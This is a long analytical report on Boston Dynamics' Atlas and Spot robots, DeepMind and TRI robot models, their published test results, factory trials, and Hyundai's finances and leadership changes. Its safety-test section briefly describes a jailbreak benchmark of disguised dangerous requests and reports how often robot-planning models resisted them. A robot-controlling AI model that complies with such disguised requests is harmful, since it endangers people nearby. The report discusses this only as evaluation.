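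Every one of these gains is larger than 100 percent, so the range of 30 to 100 percent presumably describes averages over groups of tasks, and these seven tasks are probably among the biggest improvements. They are still impressive, because success went from rare to usual rather than rising by a few points. A gap of 0 to 93 percent would be convincing even with only 20 attempts per model.

A bigger problem is that 智东西 identifies the baseline only as an earlier model, which scored zero with the dustpan. In July, DeepMind had reported 32 percent for a dustpan task. If the baseline is Gemini Robotics 2, DeepMind probably changed the robot or the task between the two tests. If it is an older model, some of the improvement had already happened by July.

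Parada described human-level dexterity as a goal in July. By November, DeepMind's page for version 2.5 listed it as something the model had achieved. The result with tongs may justify that claim for one job, but the model failed to fold a pair of trousers six times out of ten, more often than most people would.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The test most relevant to Boston Dynamics is the bracket-sorting trial with Apptronik's Apollo 2 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot had to pick the brackets in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. DeepMind reported a 96 percent success rate. The job is very close to the parts sequencing that Hyundai wants Atlas to do.

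凤凰网 pointed out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the Wilson interval is 80 to 99 percent, so as many as one attempt in five might fail in the long run. Success in 960 of 1,000 attempts would narrow the interval to 95 to 97 percent.

It is also unclear whether one success means a single bracket or a full container. If a container holds ten brackets and errors are independent, a 96% success rate per bracket would leave at least one error in about a third of containers (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), compared with 4% of containers if the rate is per container. A factory would also need to know whether the robot detected its own mistakes, because a missing bracket that stops the line costs more than one a worker can replace in a few seconds.

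Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only a little when the robot moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Apptronik sells the robot, so Cardenas has an interest in the result. But if the drop was as small as he says, the result is important, because many robots that work well in a laboratory do badly elsewhere.

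The trial is evidence that DeepMind's models can do useful factory work on a humanoid, but the VLA controlled only the robot's arms and hands, so the trial doesn't show whether the models can handle walking or balance in a factory.

### Tests of the planning model

DeepMind tested its embodied reasoning model (ER) separately. In one set of tests, the model planned jobs and gave instructions, and either a VLA or a person controlling the robot remotely carried out those instructions. The table gives the success rates Utomo reported.

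| Who or what carried out the steps | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person driving a robot remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| VLA on a simulated robot | 37.4% | 42.9% |

On a real robot, ER 2 did 14 points better when a person controlled the movement than when a VLA did. Utomo says this is because people fill in vague instructions and recover from a bad grasp. But about a quarter of the jobs failed even with a person in control, so better movement alone would not have been enough to complete them all. The operator may have caused some of those failures, and the planning presumably caused the rest.

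The lower score in simulation is a reason to be cautious about using simulated tests to predict real performance. Two of TRI's tasks also unexpectedly went better on real robots than in simulation. For one, turning a mug the right way up, the likely cause was that the simulator stopped the run too early. TRI had not explained the other.

A planner also has to know when a step is finished. ER 2 correctly judged success from video 82.4 percent of the time. Google reports that it placed video frames in the right fifth of a task 57.4 percent of the time; random guessing would be right about 20 percent of the time. An error of one fifth may do no harm in the middle of a job, but at the end it could send the robot on to the next step too soon.

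ER 2 also scored 65.7 percent at reading instruments, up from 52.8 percent for ER 1.6. DeepMind tested it on ten types of instrument, including digital displays and thermometers. If a Spot robot misread a third of the instruments on its inspection rounds, people would need to check many of its readings.

### Safety tests

Two of DeepMind's safety tests from July have published scores. One measures how well a model follows safety instructions and the other whether it recognizes that a person is close to the robot, with a threshold of one meter. DeepMind ran them on its own models and on two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Utomo gives these results:

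| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Opus 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Human proximity | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

ER 2 scored far higher than ER 1.6, partly because ER 1.6 did so poorly. DeepMind had released ER 1.6 for robots only three months earlier, but it did worse on both tests than models not built specifically for robots. On safety instructions, ER 2 leads Opus 5 by only two points.

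A proximity score of 93 percent still means seven errors in 100 cases. The score doesn't show how many of those errors were missed people, which could lead to injuries, and how many were false detections, which only waste time. Google also found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that DeepMind introduced at the same time, tests the ER model's decisions as a supervisor of the VLA. The model should refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and request human help when it is uncertain. The other two tests don't cover these decisions, and a planner that recognizes a hazard may still direct the robot to proceed. Utomo found no ASIMOV-Agentic scores in the launch post, which refers readers to a separate safety report.

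Version 2.5 added the ability to adjust the robot's movements as it works to avoid nearby hazards. DeepMind reported that safe completion of tasks rose by 33 percent near obstacles and by 43 percent near people. 智东西 gave these gains without the starting rates, and the gains mean little without those rates. If the increase is relative, 33 percent could be a rise from 30 to 40 percent, which would leave the robot failing to finish safely in three out of five attempts, or from 60 to 80 percent, which would leave it failing in one out of five.

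The last test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, consists of several hundred dangerous requests that DeepMind disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for ER 2, which companies can use to plan their robots' work. 凤凰网 noted that the higher score belongs to Argon, Google's general model, not to Gemini Robotics 2.5.

### Why the results cannot rank the models

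DeepMind's 89.6 percent success rate for precise insertion isn't comparable with the much lower rates in TRI's study. TRI made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50 percent, because differences between policies are easiest to see there. Its team warned that changing the difficulty or the number of demonstrations can raise or lower absolute success rates. For instance, the same policy would score lower if the parts were scattered more widely at the start.

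Even tasks that sound alike differ. TRI had a robot turn a mug upright, and DeepMind had one take a mug off a hook. The grippers, cameras, training data and success criteria also differed.

The two laboratories also studied different questions. TRI's results are good evidence that pretraining on many tasks helps a policy learn a new one, but TRI tested no DeepMind model. DeepMind's results are more than a year newer and cover more of what a humanoid has to do, including using fingers and legs and working on a real production line. They are weaker as experiments because the published figures lack trial counts and uncertainty intervals. The November results may also compare models that differ in design, data and computing power at once, so they can't show what caused the improvement.

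A fair comparison for Boston Dynamics' purposes would have to use the product version of Atlas. Both models would need the same demonstrations and the same low-level controller, or the test might measure the quality of the data or the balance software. A person could give both models the same step-by-step prompts in one round, and DeepMind's ER model could direct both in another. Comparing the rounds would show whether any advantage came from planning or movement.

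The evaluators should choose the tasks and define success before seeing either model tested, and they should not know which model is running. They would need to record speed, dropped parts and human interventions as well as successes. Ideally, they would also train each model more than once.

Such a test would be practical. If each of the two models attempted ten tasks 50 times, the 1,000 attempts would take about 50 hours of robot time, at three minutes each including resetting the parts. Pooling the tasks would give the evaluators about a four-in-five chance of detecting an overall difference of nine percentage points in success rate. Repeating the training would take more time and computing.

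Boston Dynamics is the company best placed to compare the two models, if its agreements allow it to run both. It may have made some comparison privately before turning to DeepMind, but it has published none.

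## What has been shown on Boston Dynamics' own robots

As of early December 2026, the large behavior model (LBM) that Boston Dynamics developed with Toyota Research Institute (TRI) is the only model from either partnership publicly shown to have controlled Atlas. On Spot, Google DeepMind's models interpret images and choose actions, while Boston Dynamics' software moves the robot.

| Date | Robot and activity | What controlled it |
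|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Atlas prototype sorts Spot parts | LBM, with a text prompt for each stage |
| October 2025 | Atlas prototype sorts roof racks at a Hyundai plant | Autonomous or nearly so; policy not named |
| January 2026 | Atlas prototype walks on stage at CES | A remote pilot |
| From April 2026 | Spot inspects industrial sites | Spot's software; Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 interprets the images |
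| 2026 | Spot tidies a home | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 chooses actions; Spot's software carries them out |
| May 2026 | Atlas lifts a refrigerator | A policy from reinforcement learning |
| From June 2026 | Atlas trains for factory jobs in Georgia | Human trainers, by teleoperation; policy not named |
| November 2026 | Atlas rolls on wheels | Model-based control and reinforcement learning |

### The workshop video of August 2025

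Atlas could work autonomously before it had a large behavior model. In a 2024 video, it moved engine covers between containers using a learned vision model. According to Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are working on their own*, the company said the video contained no "prescribed or teleoperated movements." Atlas appeared to misjudge the angle of one cover while loading it. The advance in August 2025 was that a single trained network set the targets for the hands, feet and torso throughout a long, varied job.

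In that video, the Atlas prototype put away parts of Spot robots. It took legs from a cart, folded them and placed them on a shelf. Then it picked up face plates, pulled out a bin on the bottom shelf and put the plates in it. Once the cart was empty, it turned to a blue bin behind it and moved the remaining parts by the handful into a wheeled tub. Boston Dynamics gave the policy one text prompt for each of the three stages, and nobody operated the robot.

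About 45 seconds into the video, someone pushes the box away with a hockey stick, and Atlas grabs it, pulls it closer and continues to empty it, as *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot shows off whole-body moves* (2025) describes. A robot replaying a fixed motion would have reached where the box had been. But the team had trained the policy on demonstrations of recovery, and it is not known whether these included a box that moved away, so Atlas may have handled something new or repeated a response that an operator had shown it.

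The company's most striking examples of object handling came from the legless test stand, where one policy tied a rope, flipped a barstool, spread a tablecloth and handled a 10 kg car tire. These tasks demand a lot of the arms and hands, but the stand can't fall over, so they don't show that Atlas could do them while balancing.

Boston Dynamics did not cut the workshop video. This rules out the possibility that an editor joined the best moments of several attempts, and it shows that the policy could do the whole job at least once. It doesn't show how often the policy succeeded. Suppose a policy completes a job in only one attempt out of five. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

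1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A team with such a policy could film ten attempts and would probably get a good video. Nothing suggests that the Atlas policy was this unreliable, but a single successful take can't rule it out. Boston Dynamics wrote that it had an "established baseline of tasks and performance," so it presumably has unpublished success rates. It also didn't compare the robot's speed with a worker's or say how many hours Atlas could run without help.

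### Roof racks at Hyundai's Georgia plant

In October 2025, Atlas practiced sorting roof racks for the assembly line at Hyundai's new car plant near Savannah, Georgia, according to The American Bazaar. Boston Dynamics had invited the CBS program *60 Minutes* to watch, according to CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, and the program showed the robot at work on January 4, 2026. Zack Jackowski, then the general manager for Atlas, told the program that the robot had never left the laboratory to do real work until then. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) summarizes the broadcast.

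This was probably the parts-sequencing trial that Crowe described as a recently completed "proof of concept" for Hyundai, since sorting racks for an assembly line is a form of sequencing. In its product launch, Boston Dynamics wrote of a "completed deployment" with Hyundai in 2025. That is a stronger claim, because a deployment usually means that the customer relies on the robot, while a proof of concept tests whether it can do the job at all. Later coverage supports Crowe's description. In 2026, Van Houten wrote in *Our robotic future* that the first industrial deployments of Atlas were still "slated" for the Georgia plant.

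Accounts of the robot's independence also differ slightly. According to The Robot Report's summary, Atlas sorted the racks without human help, but according to heise's *Atlas sorts car parts*, it worked "largely without human assistance." The difference could be important because if a worker has to free a stuck rack every ten minutes, the factory still needs someone near the robot. Neither Hyundai nor Boston Dynamics has published the number of racks, the error rate, the time per rack or the number of interventions.

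The companies haven't named the policy either. The most likely candidate is an LBM or a successor to one. On *60 Minutes*, Kuindersma described training from teleoperated demonstrations, which is how the joint team trained the LBM. Boston Dynamics credits Kevin Bergamin, who demonstrated the teleoperation, as one of the engineers who built the LBM. But Boston Dynamics also uses GR00T, Nvidia's framework for humanoid robots, so this evidence isn't conclusive. A DeepMind vision-language-action model (VLA) is much less likely, because Boston Dynamics had not yet begun its joint research with DeepMind.

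### Motion capture on television and a pilot at CES

The *60 Minutes* report showed a second way of training Atlas, for whole-body movements. Correspondent Bill Whitaker did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit. More than 4,000 simulated copies of Atlas then practiced for six hours to match his motion, because Atlas has different proportions and could not simply copy his joint angles. The simulation included slippery floors, slopes and stiff joints to make the skill more likely to work on a real robot.

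Even if the simulation ran no faster than real time, that would be 24,000 hours of practice, or more than two and a half years for a single robot. For movements that a simulator can reproduce well, training in simulation needs only a short human example, while teaching Atlas to sort parts by teleoperation takes many examples.

Atlas fell when it tried a duck walk. Kuindersma welcomed the fall as a chance to learn about the system. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a 90 kg robot that falls in a factory could injure someone. He also acknowledged that no humanoid could yet put on clothes, or pour a cup of coffee and walk with it, nearly as well as a person. Robert Playter, then chief executive, said Atlas could be several years away from working full-time at Hyundai.

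Atlas first appeared in public the next day, at CES in Las Vegas. It got up from the floor, walked around the stage for several minutes, waved and swiveled its head. WBUR (2026) reported that an engineer piloted it from nearby and that Jackowski said Atlas would move on its own in real use. Boston Dynamics said the robot on stage was the prototype. The product version appeared later, from behind a curtain.

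A pilot tells Atlas where to go, while software keeps it balanced. The live appearance was therefore a decent test of the joints and the balance controller, but it could not show whether an AI model can decide what the robot should do. Crowe reported that Boston Dynamics was running further demonstrations at its booth that week, some autonomous and some teleoperated, but did not name the models used in the autonomous ones.

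### Gemini on Spot

The first documented commercial use of DeepMind's models on a Boston Dynamics robot was on Spot. On April 8, 2026, Boston Dynamics switched customers of its visual inspection service, AIVI-Learning, to a version that uses Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, DeepMind's embodied reasoning (ER) model. Boston Dynamics says the service's jobs include reading gauges, counting pallets, spotting puddles and estimating how full a sight glass is. Customers can also see the model's reasoning steps, which helps them find out why a reading was wrong.

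To read a dial, the model zooms in on the picture, marks points such as the tip of the needle and the nearest numbers, and then writes and runs a short program to work out the proportions. If the needle is three quarters of the way from 40 to 60, for instance, the reading is 55. The model also has to allow for the camera's angle and read the unit.

Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* repeats DeepMind's success rates for the task:

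| Model | Instrument reading |
|---|---|
| ER 1.5 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model | 67% |
| ER 1.6 | 86% |
| ER 1.6 with zooming and code | 93% |

These April figures are hard to reconcile with the 52.8 percent that the same ER 1.6 scored in DeepMind's July test, which was presumably harder. Neither test shows how well the model will read a particular factory's gauges. Boston Dynamics promised higher accuracy but published no accuracy rates from customers' sites.

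The best long-term figures for Spot come from GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that two Spots at its Singapore plant walked about 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections between April and mid-November 2026, or roughly 400 a day between them, with a mission success rate of 99 percent. The article doesn't name the model that analyzed the images. A "mission" is normally a planned round of inspections, so the 99 percent probably measures whether Spot finished its rounds, and a round could count as a success even if the software misread a gauge. GlobalFoundries had also used Spot in Vermont for more than four years, so much of this reliability must predate Gemini.

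In another demonstration, Spot followed a handwritten list on a whiteboard to tidy a home, picking up shoes and soda cans. The project grew out of a 2025 hackathon at Boston Dynamics and used the older Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In a Boston Dynamics article, two of the company's engineers explained that they gave the model a few tools, each a short program that made Spot do one thing: go to a place, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it or put it down.

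To put away a shoe, the model requested an image, located the shoe in it and called the pickup tool. The tool returned the result, for example that Spot had picked up the object or couldn't because its hand was full, and the model used it to choose the next action. Spot's existing software handled walking, navigation and grasping. The model could act only through its tools, which kept the robot's behavior predictable.

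The engineers did not have to write the logic of each chore, but they still had to describe the robot to the model. The instruction "take a picture" did not work well by itself, so they had to add that the gripper camera was usually the most informative and that the front cameras were too low to see the top of a raised surface. Writing these descriptions is much easier than programming, but small changes in wording made noticeable differences, and a poorly worded description can make the robot behave badly.

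Boston Dynamics called the project experimental and gave no success rate. In all of this work, as in Google's snack-fetching demonstration with ER 2, a Gemini model sent Spot commands and Boston Dynamics' own software controlled the robot's movements. No one has publicly shown a DeepMind VLA controlling any Boston Dynamics robot.

### Atlas after the DeepMind announcement

The new Atlas results of 2026 demonstrated strength and balance more than reasoning. In May, Boston Dynamics showed Atlas lifting a refrigerator. The robot's hands and cameras are not enough to lift something so large, so it also has to brace its body against the object and adjust to the weight. Robotics and Automation News (2026) attributes the skill to reinforcement learning, with the equivalent of millions of hours of practice in parallel simulations.

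In November, Boston Dynamics put wheels on Atlas so it could roll quickly over flat ground and still use its legs on obstacles. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026) describes this as an experiment that combined conventional model-based control with reinforcement learning. Both projects extend the company's existing expertise in movement and don't depend on the general knowledge that Gemini was supposed to add.

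The factory work continued at a training center on the site of Hyundai's Georgia plant. The center began pilot operations in June 2026 and opened fully on September 22. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reported that Atlas was learning to prepare materials for logistics and to sort parts in the order of assembly. Trainers were teleoperating the robots, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Teleoperation is the usual way to record demonstrations. In mid-November, Boston Dynamics was still training Atlas and validating its work there.

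Boston Dynamics had promised in January that customers would be able to adapt Atlas to their own application "in less than a day." The months of work in Georgia don't necessarily contradict this. Teaching a robot a new variation of a job may take a day, while proving that it can do the job safely and reliably takes much longer. The company has not published a test of the claim.

Tests of Atlas at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will begin in early 2027, according to a November article in The Korea Daily. Contrary to the article's headline, the robot has not yet been deployed to a chip factory. The tests are partly meant to find out which tasks suit Atlas, so any regular work is further away.

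DeepMind's humanoid demonstration in July and the factory trial it reported in November both used Apptronik's Apollo 2. Several ordinary reasons could explain why Gemini has not been demonstrated on Atlas. The joint research had not begun in January, the product version has new hands that need new training data, and DeepMind had worked with Apptronik for longer. After the April upgrade, Boston Dynamics wrote in its article about Spot that the partnership was still "early" and that it looked forward to the work on Atlas. The companies may have results they haven't released, but eleven months after the announcement, there is no public evidence that Gemini makes Atlas better at anything.

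### Hyundai's targets for 2028 and 2030

Hyundai's 2028 target for parts sequencing may have become slightly less ambitious. In January 2026, Crowe reported that Atlas would be sequencing "at scale" in 2028. According to IT之家, Hyundai said in July that deployment would begin in Georgia in 2028, with sequencing as the first job. Hyundai could meet both targets by adding robots quickly, but a few robots at one plant would meet only the July target.

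| Task | Target | Public record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts sequencing | 2028 | Practice with roof racks in October 2025; further training from June 2026; no success rates |
| Parts assembly | By 2030 | No demonstration of Atlas fitting car parts together |

Sequencing looks achievable because Atlas has already done a version of it, and Apptronik's robot has done a similar job with DeepMind's models at Mercedes-Benz. The remaining question is reliability. On a line that makes 60 cars an hour and needs one part from Atlas for each, a robot that gets 99 percent of the parts right would make about five mistakes in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9 percent, it would make about one every two shifts.

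Boston Dynamics could test for the higher figure before 2028. If a robot handles n parts in a row without an error, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing an error rate below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 parts without a mistake, or 50 hours of work at one part a minute. Evaluators would have to include the variations found in a real factory, such as badly stacked parts and changing light, and count every human intervention as a failure.

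Assembling parts is a bigger step than sequencing them. To sequence a part, the robot has to choose the right one and put it in the right slot, where an error of a centimeter may not matter. Assembly often requires lining the part up within a millimeter or so, pushing with the right force and noticing when it jams. People do much of this by touch, which the Atlas LBM lacked.

The product version's hands have touch sensors, but a model still has to learn to use them. The ER model on Spot relies on vision alone because the internet has little data about touch, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. Boston Dynamics will probably have to record most of the touch data on its own robots.

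## Who supplies the models, the data, the staff and the money

Boston Dynamics wrote the software that keeps Atlas upright and built the 2025 large behavior model (LBM) with Toyota Research Institute (TRI). It has turned to Google DeepMind for general reasoning and new vision-language-action models (VLAs). Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai Motor Group, supplies money, parts, factories and data. Some of these suppliers would be much harder to replace than others.

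### Suppliers by part

| Part of Atlas | Who supplies it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and motion control | Boston Dynamics, with the Robotics and AI Institute on reinforcement learning | In use |
| Task policies | Boston Dynamics with TRI | Ran the prototype in August 2025 |
| New VLAs | DeepMind with Boston Dynamics | No public demonstration on Atlas |
| General reasoning | DeepMind | In use on Spot; no public demonstration on Atlas |
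| Training data | Boston Dynamics and Hyundai; TRI for the 2025 policy | Atlas is training in Georgia |
| Onboard computing | Nvidia | In the product version |
| Actuators | Hyundai Mobis | Production planned at cost |

The Robotics and AI Institute joined the work on Atlas in February 2025, four months after TRI. Boston Dynamics (2025) announced that the company and the institute would set up a shared training pipeline for reinforcement learning so that Atlas could move around and handle objects at the same time. Hyundai funds the institute and Raibert directs it, so it is closer to a sister laboratory than to an outside supplier.

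Boston Dynamics also has its own AI staff, which it credits with developing Atlas's behaviors through teleoperated demonstrations and reinforcement learning in simulation. Sixteen of its people contributed to the LBM. In 2026, it announced a new 323,000-square-foot facility in Waltham, Massachusetts, though the building's larger size is little indication of how many people there will train models.

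Zachary Jackowski, now Boston Dynamics' chief product and technology officer, said the company's main advantage was understanding customers and the whole robot, down to the smallest details. In Hyundai Motor Group's *Zachary Jackowski, Chief Product and Technology Officer of Boston Dynamics*, he told potential recruits that they could get whatever resources they needed, "even if they're really big things like data centers." That suggests the company wants to train large models, but he was speaking in a recruitment interview and did not name any model it was training.

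The product version of Atlas runs on Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. DeepMind's VLA will have to work on that hardware if it is to run on the robot itself. Boston Dynamics also uses Nvidia's GR00T framework, so Nvidia could supply more of the software if the work with DeepMind went badly.

Nvidia also deals directly with Hyundai. In June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, in Seoul, and the two companies set out an expanded plan to turn robotics research into industrial products. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) placed Atlas at the center of that alliance. Boston Dynamics' choice of suppliers therefore depends partly on relationships that its parent company manages.

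### Hyundai's money and its deadlines

Boston Dynamics lost 2.64 billion yuan (roughly $370 million) in 2025 and about 8.5 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) over the five years from 2021, according to 易玉琴 (2026), in *波士顿动力，等来救兵？*. Its 2025 revenue was around $130 million, so it needs an owner willing to cover its losses and could not pay for a general model like Gemini out of its own income.

Hyundai's stake in Boston Dynamics rose from 80 percent in 2021 to 88 percent by January 2026. Manufacturing Dive reports that Hyundai bought SoftBank's remaining shares in July and now owns the whole company. The purchase removed the only large outside shareholder that might have objected to a decision made to benefit Hyundai's factories, but it did not change who makes any part of Atlas.

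The parent company also controls much of the robot's cost. Amanda McMaster, Boston Dynamics' chief financial officer, said that actuators make up about 70 percent of Atlas's bill of materials and that Hyundai Mobis will produce them at cost (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*). An independent supplier would normally add a profit margin, so if Boston Dynamics had to buy its actuators elsewhere, it would pay more for them and also face a redesign.

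Hyundai is also providing the demand. It plans to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years. McMaster spoke of a commitment to about 50,000 robots, which may include Spot and Stretch or cover a longer period. Pearl repeats expert estimates that one Atlas cost $130,000 to $140,000 to build and that this would fall to $30,000 once the company had made 50,000. Hyundai's planned 25,000 would be half that number, though McMaster's figure would reach it if all the robots were Atlases.

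In return, Hyundai wants working robots soon. *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* (Jones, 2026) reports, citing former employees, that the company was under pressure to speed up deliveries and was making only about four Atlas robots a month. At that rate, building 25,000 robots would take more than 500 years. Hyundai plans a U.S. factory that can make 30,000 a year.

Google, which previously owned Boston Dynamics, was also impatient for returns. In November 2015, Jonathan Rosenberg, who was temporarily in charge of Google's robotics business, wanted revenue to cover costs within a few years. He also wanted no more than about 30 percent of resources to go to projects that would take ten years, according to meeting records published by Bloomberg and recounted in *谁在改造波士顿动力？* (具身志, 2026). Google announced the sale of Boston Dynamics less than two years later.

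Unlike Google when it owned Boston Dynamics, Hyundai has a use for the robots in its own plants, so it has more reason to wait. But it has also set a 2028 deadline. A company with ten years might train its own model, but with two or three, it is much safer to start with a partner's model that already works on other robots.

### Where the 2026 robots and the factory data go

When Boston Dynamics unveiled the product version in January 2026, it had already committed all of that year's deployments to DeepMind and to Hyundai's Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), the training center in Georgia. It did not say how many robots each would get. If production stayed near four a month, they would have only about 50 to share, although the company told Jones that it was quickly expanding capacity.

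TRI was not on the list. Its absence is better evidence of Boston Dynamics' priorities than the praise in the company's press releases, because robots were scarce and one given to DeepMind could not go to someone else. But its absence doesn't prove that the Toyota work had ended, since the joint team had developed its LBM on the prototype and a legless test stand and could have continued to use them.

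Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) attributed robotics' slow progress partly to a shortage of data. That shortage gave DeepMind good reason to want its own Atlas fleet, which it can use to record data in its own building, under its supervision.

The RMAC gives Boston Dynamics and Hyundai data that does not pass through DeepMind's laboratory. The center imitates real factory conditions, and Hyundai's plants supply it with data. Crowe reported that a Hyundai manufacturing executive said at CES, "No company has more real-world data than Hyundai Motor Group."

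The executive's claim is hard to check, and much of a carmaker's data is of limited use for training a policy. Factory records can show which part goes to which station, how often the order changes and how long each step takes, which can help engineers build realistic practice tasks and test the robot on the cases that matter. But the records don't contain the hand movements and joint readings that an imitation policy learns from, so trainers in Georgia still have to control Atlas as it does the work.

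But even a small center can record a lot. If ten robots each produced six usable hours of demonstrations per working day, the center would collect 300 hours in a five-day week. In two weeks, it would have more than the 545 hours in the TRI-Ramen collection that helped train the Atlas LBM, and in six weeks, more than the 1,700 hours on which TRI pretrained its tabletop models. The recordings would also come from the right robot, with the right hands, doing the jobs Hyundai wants done. But they would cover far fewer kinds of task than TRI's data, which matters if Atlas is to learn new jobs quickly.

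Lee reports that Hyundai plans to move the center in 2027 to a new building about ten times as large. By then, Boston Dynamics will probably need TRI's recordings much less than it did in 2025. It will still need a model with broad general knowledge, because more recordings of car parts will not teach a robot about unrelated objects, such as fire extinguishers.

Hyundai may have a stronger claim to this data than Boston Dynamics, because the center stands on Hyundai's land and uses data from Hyundai's factories. Neither company has published the terms. Which company owns the data makes little practical difference as long as Hyundai owns all of Boston Dynamics. It would matter a great deal if Hyundai sold shares in Boston Dynamics, since investors would want to know which company owned the recordings.

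Access to the factories may also depend on their workers. Kia's union has demanded a special body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads, according to IT之家. Hyundai's vice chairman, Jang Jae-hoon, has responded to fears about jobs by saying people will still have to operate, train and maintain the robots.

### Departures and a new chief executive

Boston Dynamics lost most of its senior leadership in the six months around the DeepMind announcement.

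| Person | Role at Boston Dynamics | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Saunders | Chief technology officer | Joined DeepMind in November 2025 |
| Robert Playter | Chief executive | Retired; last day February 27, 2026 |
| Scott Kuindersma | Head of robotics research, co-leader of the TRI project | Announced that he would leave on February 27, 2026 |
| Rohit Prasad | Chief executive | Arrived from Amazon on October 7, 2026 |

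Wessling (2026) reported in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down* that Playter, who joined the company in 1994, planned to retire. The chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer left after him. Former employees told Jones that the board pushed the executives out because it was unhappy that competitors were catching up. A company spokesperson instead attributed the changes to Boston Dynamics' need for a structure suited to mass production. Both accounts could be true, and neither mentions a disagreement about AI suppliers.

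McMaster ran the company from February until October. She reorganized the whole company about two weeks after taking over. "We have been very slow to make it," she told Fortune.

Saunders became DeepMind's vice president of hardware engineering two months before the partnership was announced. He knows in detail how Atlas and Spot work, so DeepMind has less need to ask Boston Dynamics how a robot should be built. His expertise is in robot bodies, so he did not take Boston Dynamics' knowledge of machine learning with him. His move may have made the partnership easier to arrange, though neither company has described any part he played in it.

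Kuindersma's departure matters more for the Toyota project. Star News Korea (2026) reported his resignation in February, a month after TRI spun out Walden Robotics under Russ Tedrake. Both leaders of the joint project had therefore left it by March 2026. A partnership between two laboratories usually depends on a few people who want it to work, and these were the two most important, although research can survive a change of leaders and the engineers who built the LBM may well have stayed.

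Kuindersma may also have gone to DeepMind. Komo's *Who are Boston Dynamics's decision-makers?*, an entry in a business directory, lists him as expected to join in June 2026. The entry dates his departure to January, which conflicts with Star News Korea's account, so the move needs better confirmation. If he did join, DeepMind now employs both Boston Dynamics' former technology chief and the person who led its side of the LBM work.

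Prasad, the new chief executive, comes from AI rather than robotics. He spent 12 years at Amazon, where he helped develop the voice assistant Alexa and later led work on Nova, Amazon's family of foundation models, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). Few other candidates to run a robot company would know as much about building a large model in-house. He is also expected to join the board.

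Coverage of Prasad's appointment contains no statement from him on whether Boston Dynamics will do so. Pearl quotes part of his statement, in which he says the company is "uniquely positioned to advance Physical AI through its world-class robotics expertise." Physical AI is the industry's term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, and a company can advance it with its own models or someone else's. KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*, citing Reuters, reports that Boston Dynamics said Prasad would bring experience in turning breakthroughs in physical AI into commercial success. That describes a job of selling products, which he could do with either kind of model.

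Pearl expects Prasad to repeat something like his work at Amazon, where he began building internal models after the release of ChatGPT. But Amazon gave him a team of thousands for that, while Komo puts Boston Dynamics' entire workforce at about 1,500. A smaller project is more plausible, such as building a VLA for Atlas from a model another laboratory has already trained. Prasad's experience would also be useful if he only had to judge DeepMind's models and negotiate for better access to them.

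### DeepMind's other partners

DeepMind wants Gemini to control many kinds of robot. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind taps Boston Dynamics' former CTO* compared the plan to Android, the Google operating system that competing phone makers install on their hardware. DeepMind's partners include Boston Dynamics, Apptronik and Agile Robots, and many other companies are testing its models.

The advantage for Boston Dynamics is that a model trained on data from many robots may learn skills that no single robot maker could afford to record, and DeepMind can spread the cost of development over many partners.

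The disadvantage is that Atlas's competitors can get much the same intelligence. If Apollo 2 and Atlas both run Gemini Robotics, customers will choose between them on strength, reliability, price and service. Boston Dynamics builds strong, reliable robots and has a service organization that most humanoid start-ups lack, so it might be happy to compete on those terms. But it could no longer claim that its robot was smarter, unless its own data or engineering made Gemini work better on Atlas than on Apollo.

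Apptronik's humanoid has already sorted parts with DeepMind's models in Mercedes-Benz plants, so DeepMind does not need Atlas to show that Gemini can work in a car factory. That weakens Boston Dynamics' bargaining position, although a fleet of unusually strong and agile robots is still very valuable to a laboratory that is short of data.

### Toyota and Hyundai as rivals

Toyota and Hyundai compete to sell cars around the world, and their rivalry may have contributed to Boston Dynamics' turn to DeepMind. This is an inference, though there is some evidence for it. No one at either carmaker, Boston Dynamics or TRI appears to have given this explanation, and Crowe doesn't mention it in reporting on the new partnership.

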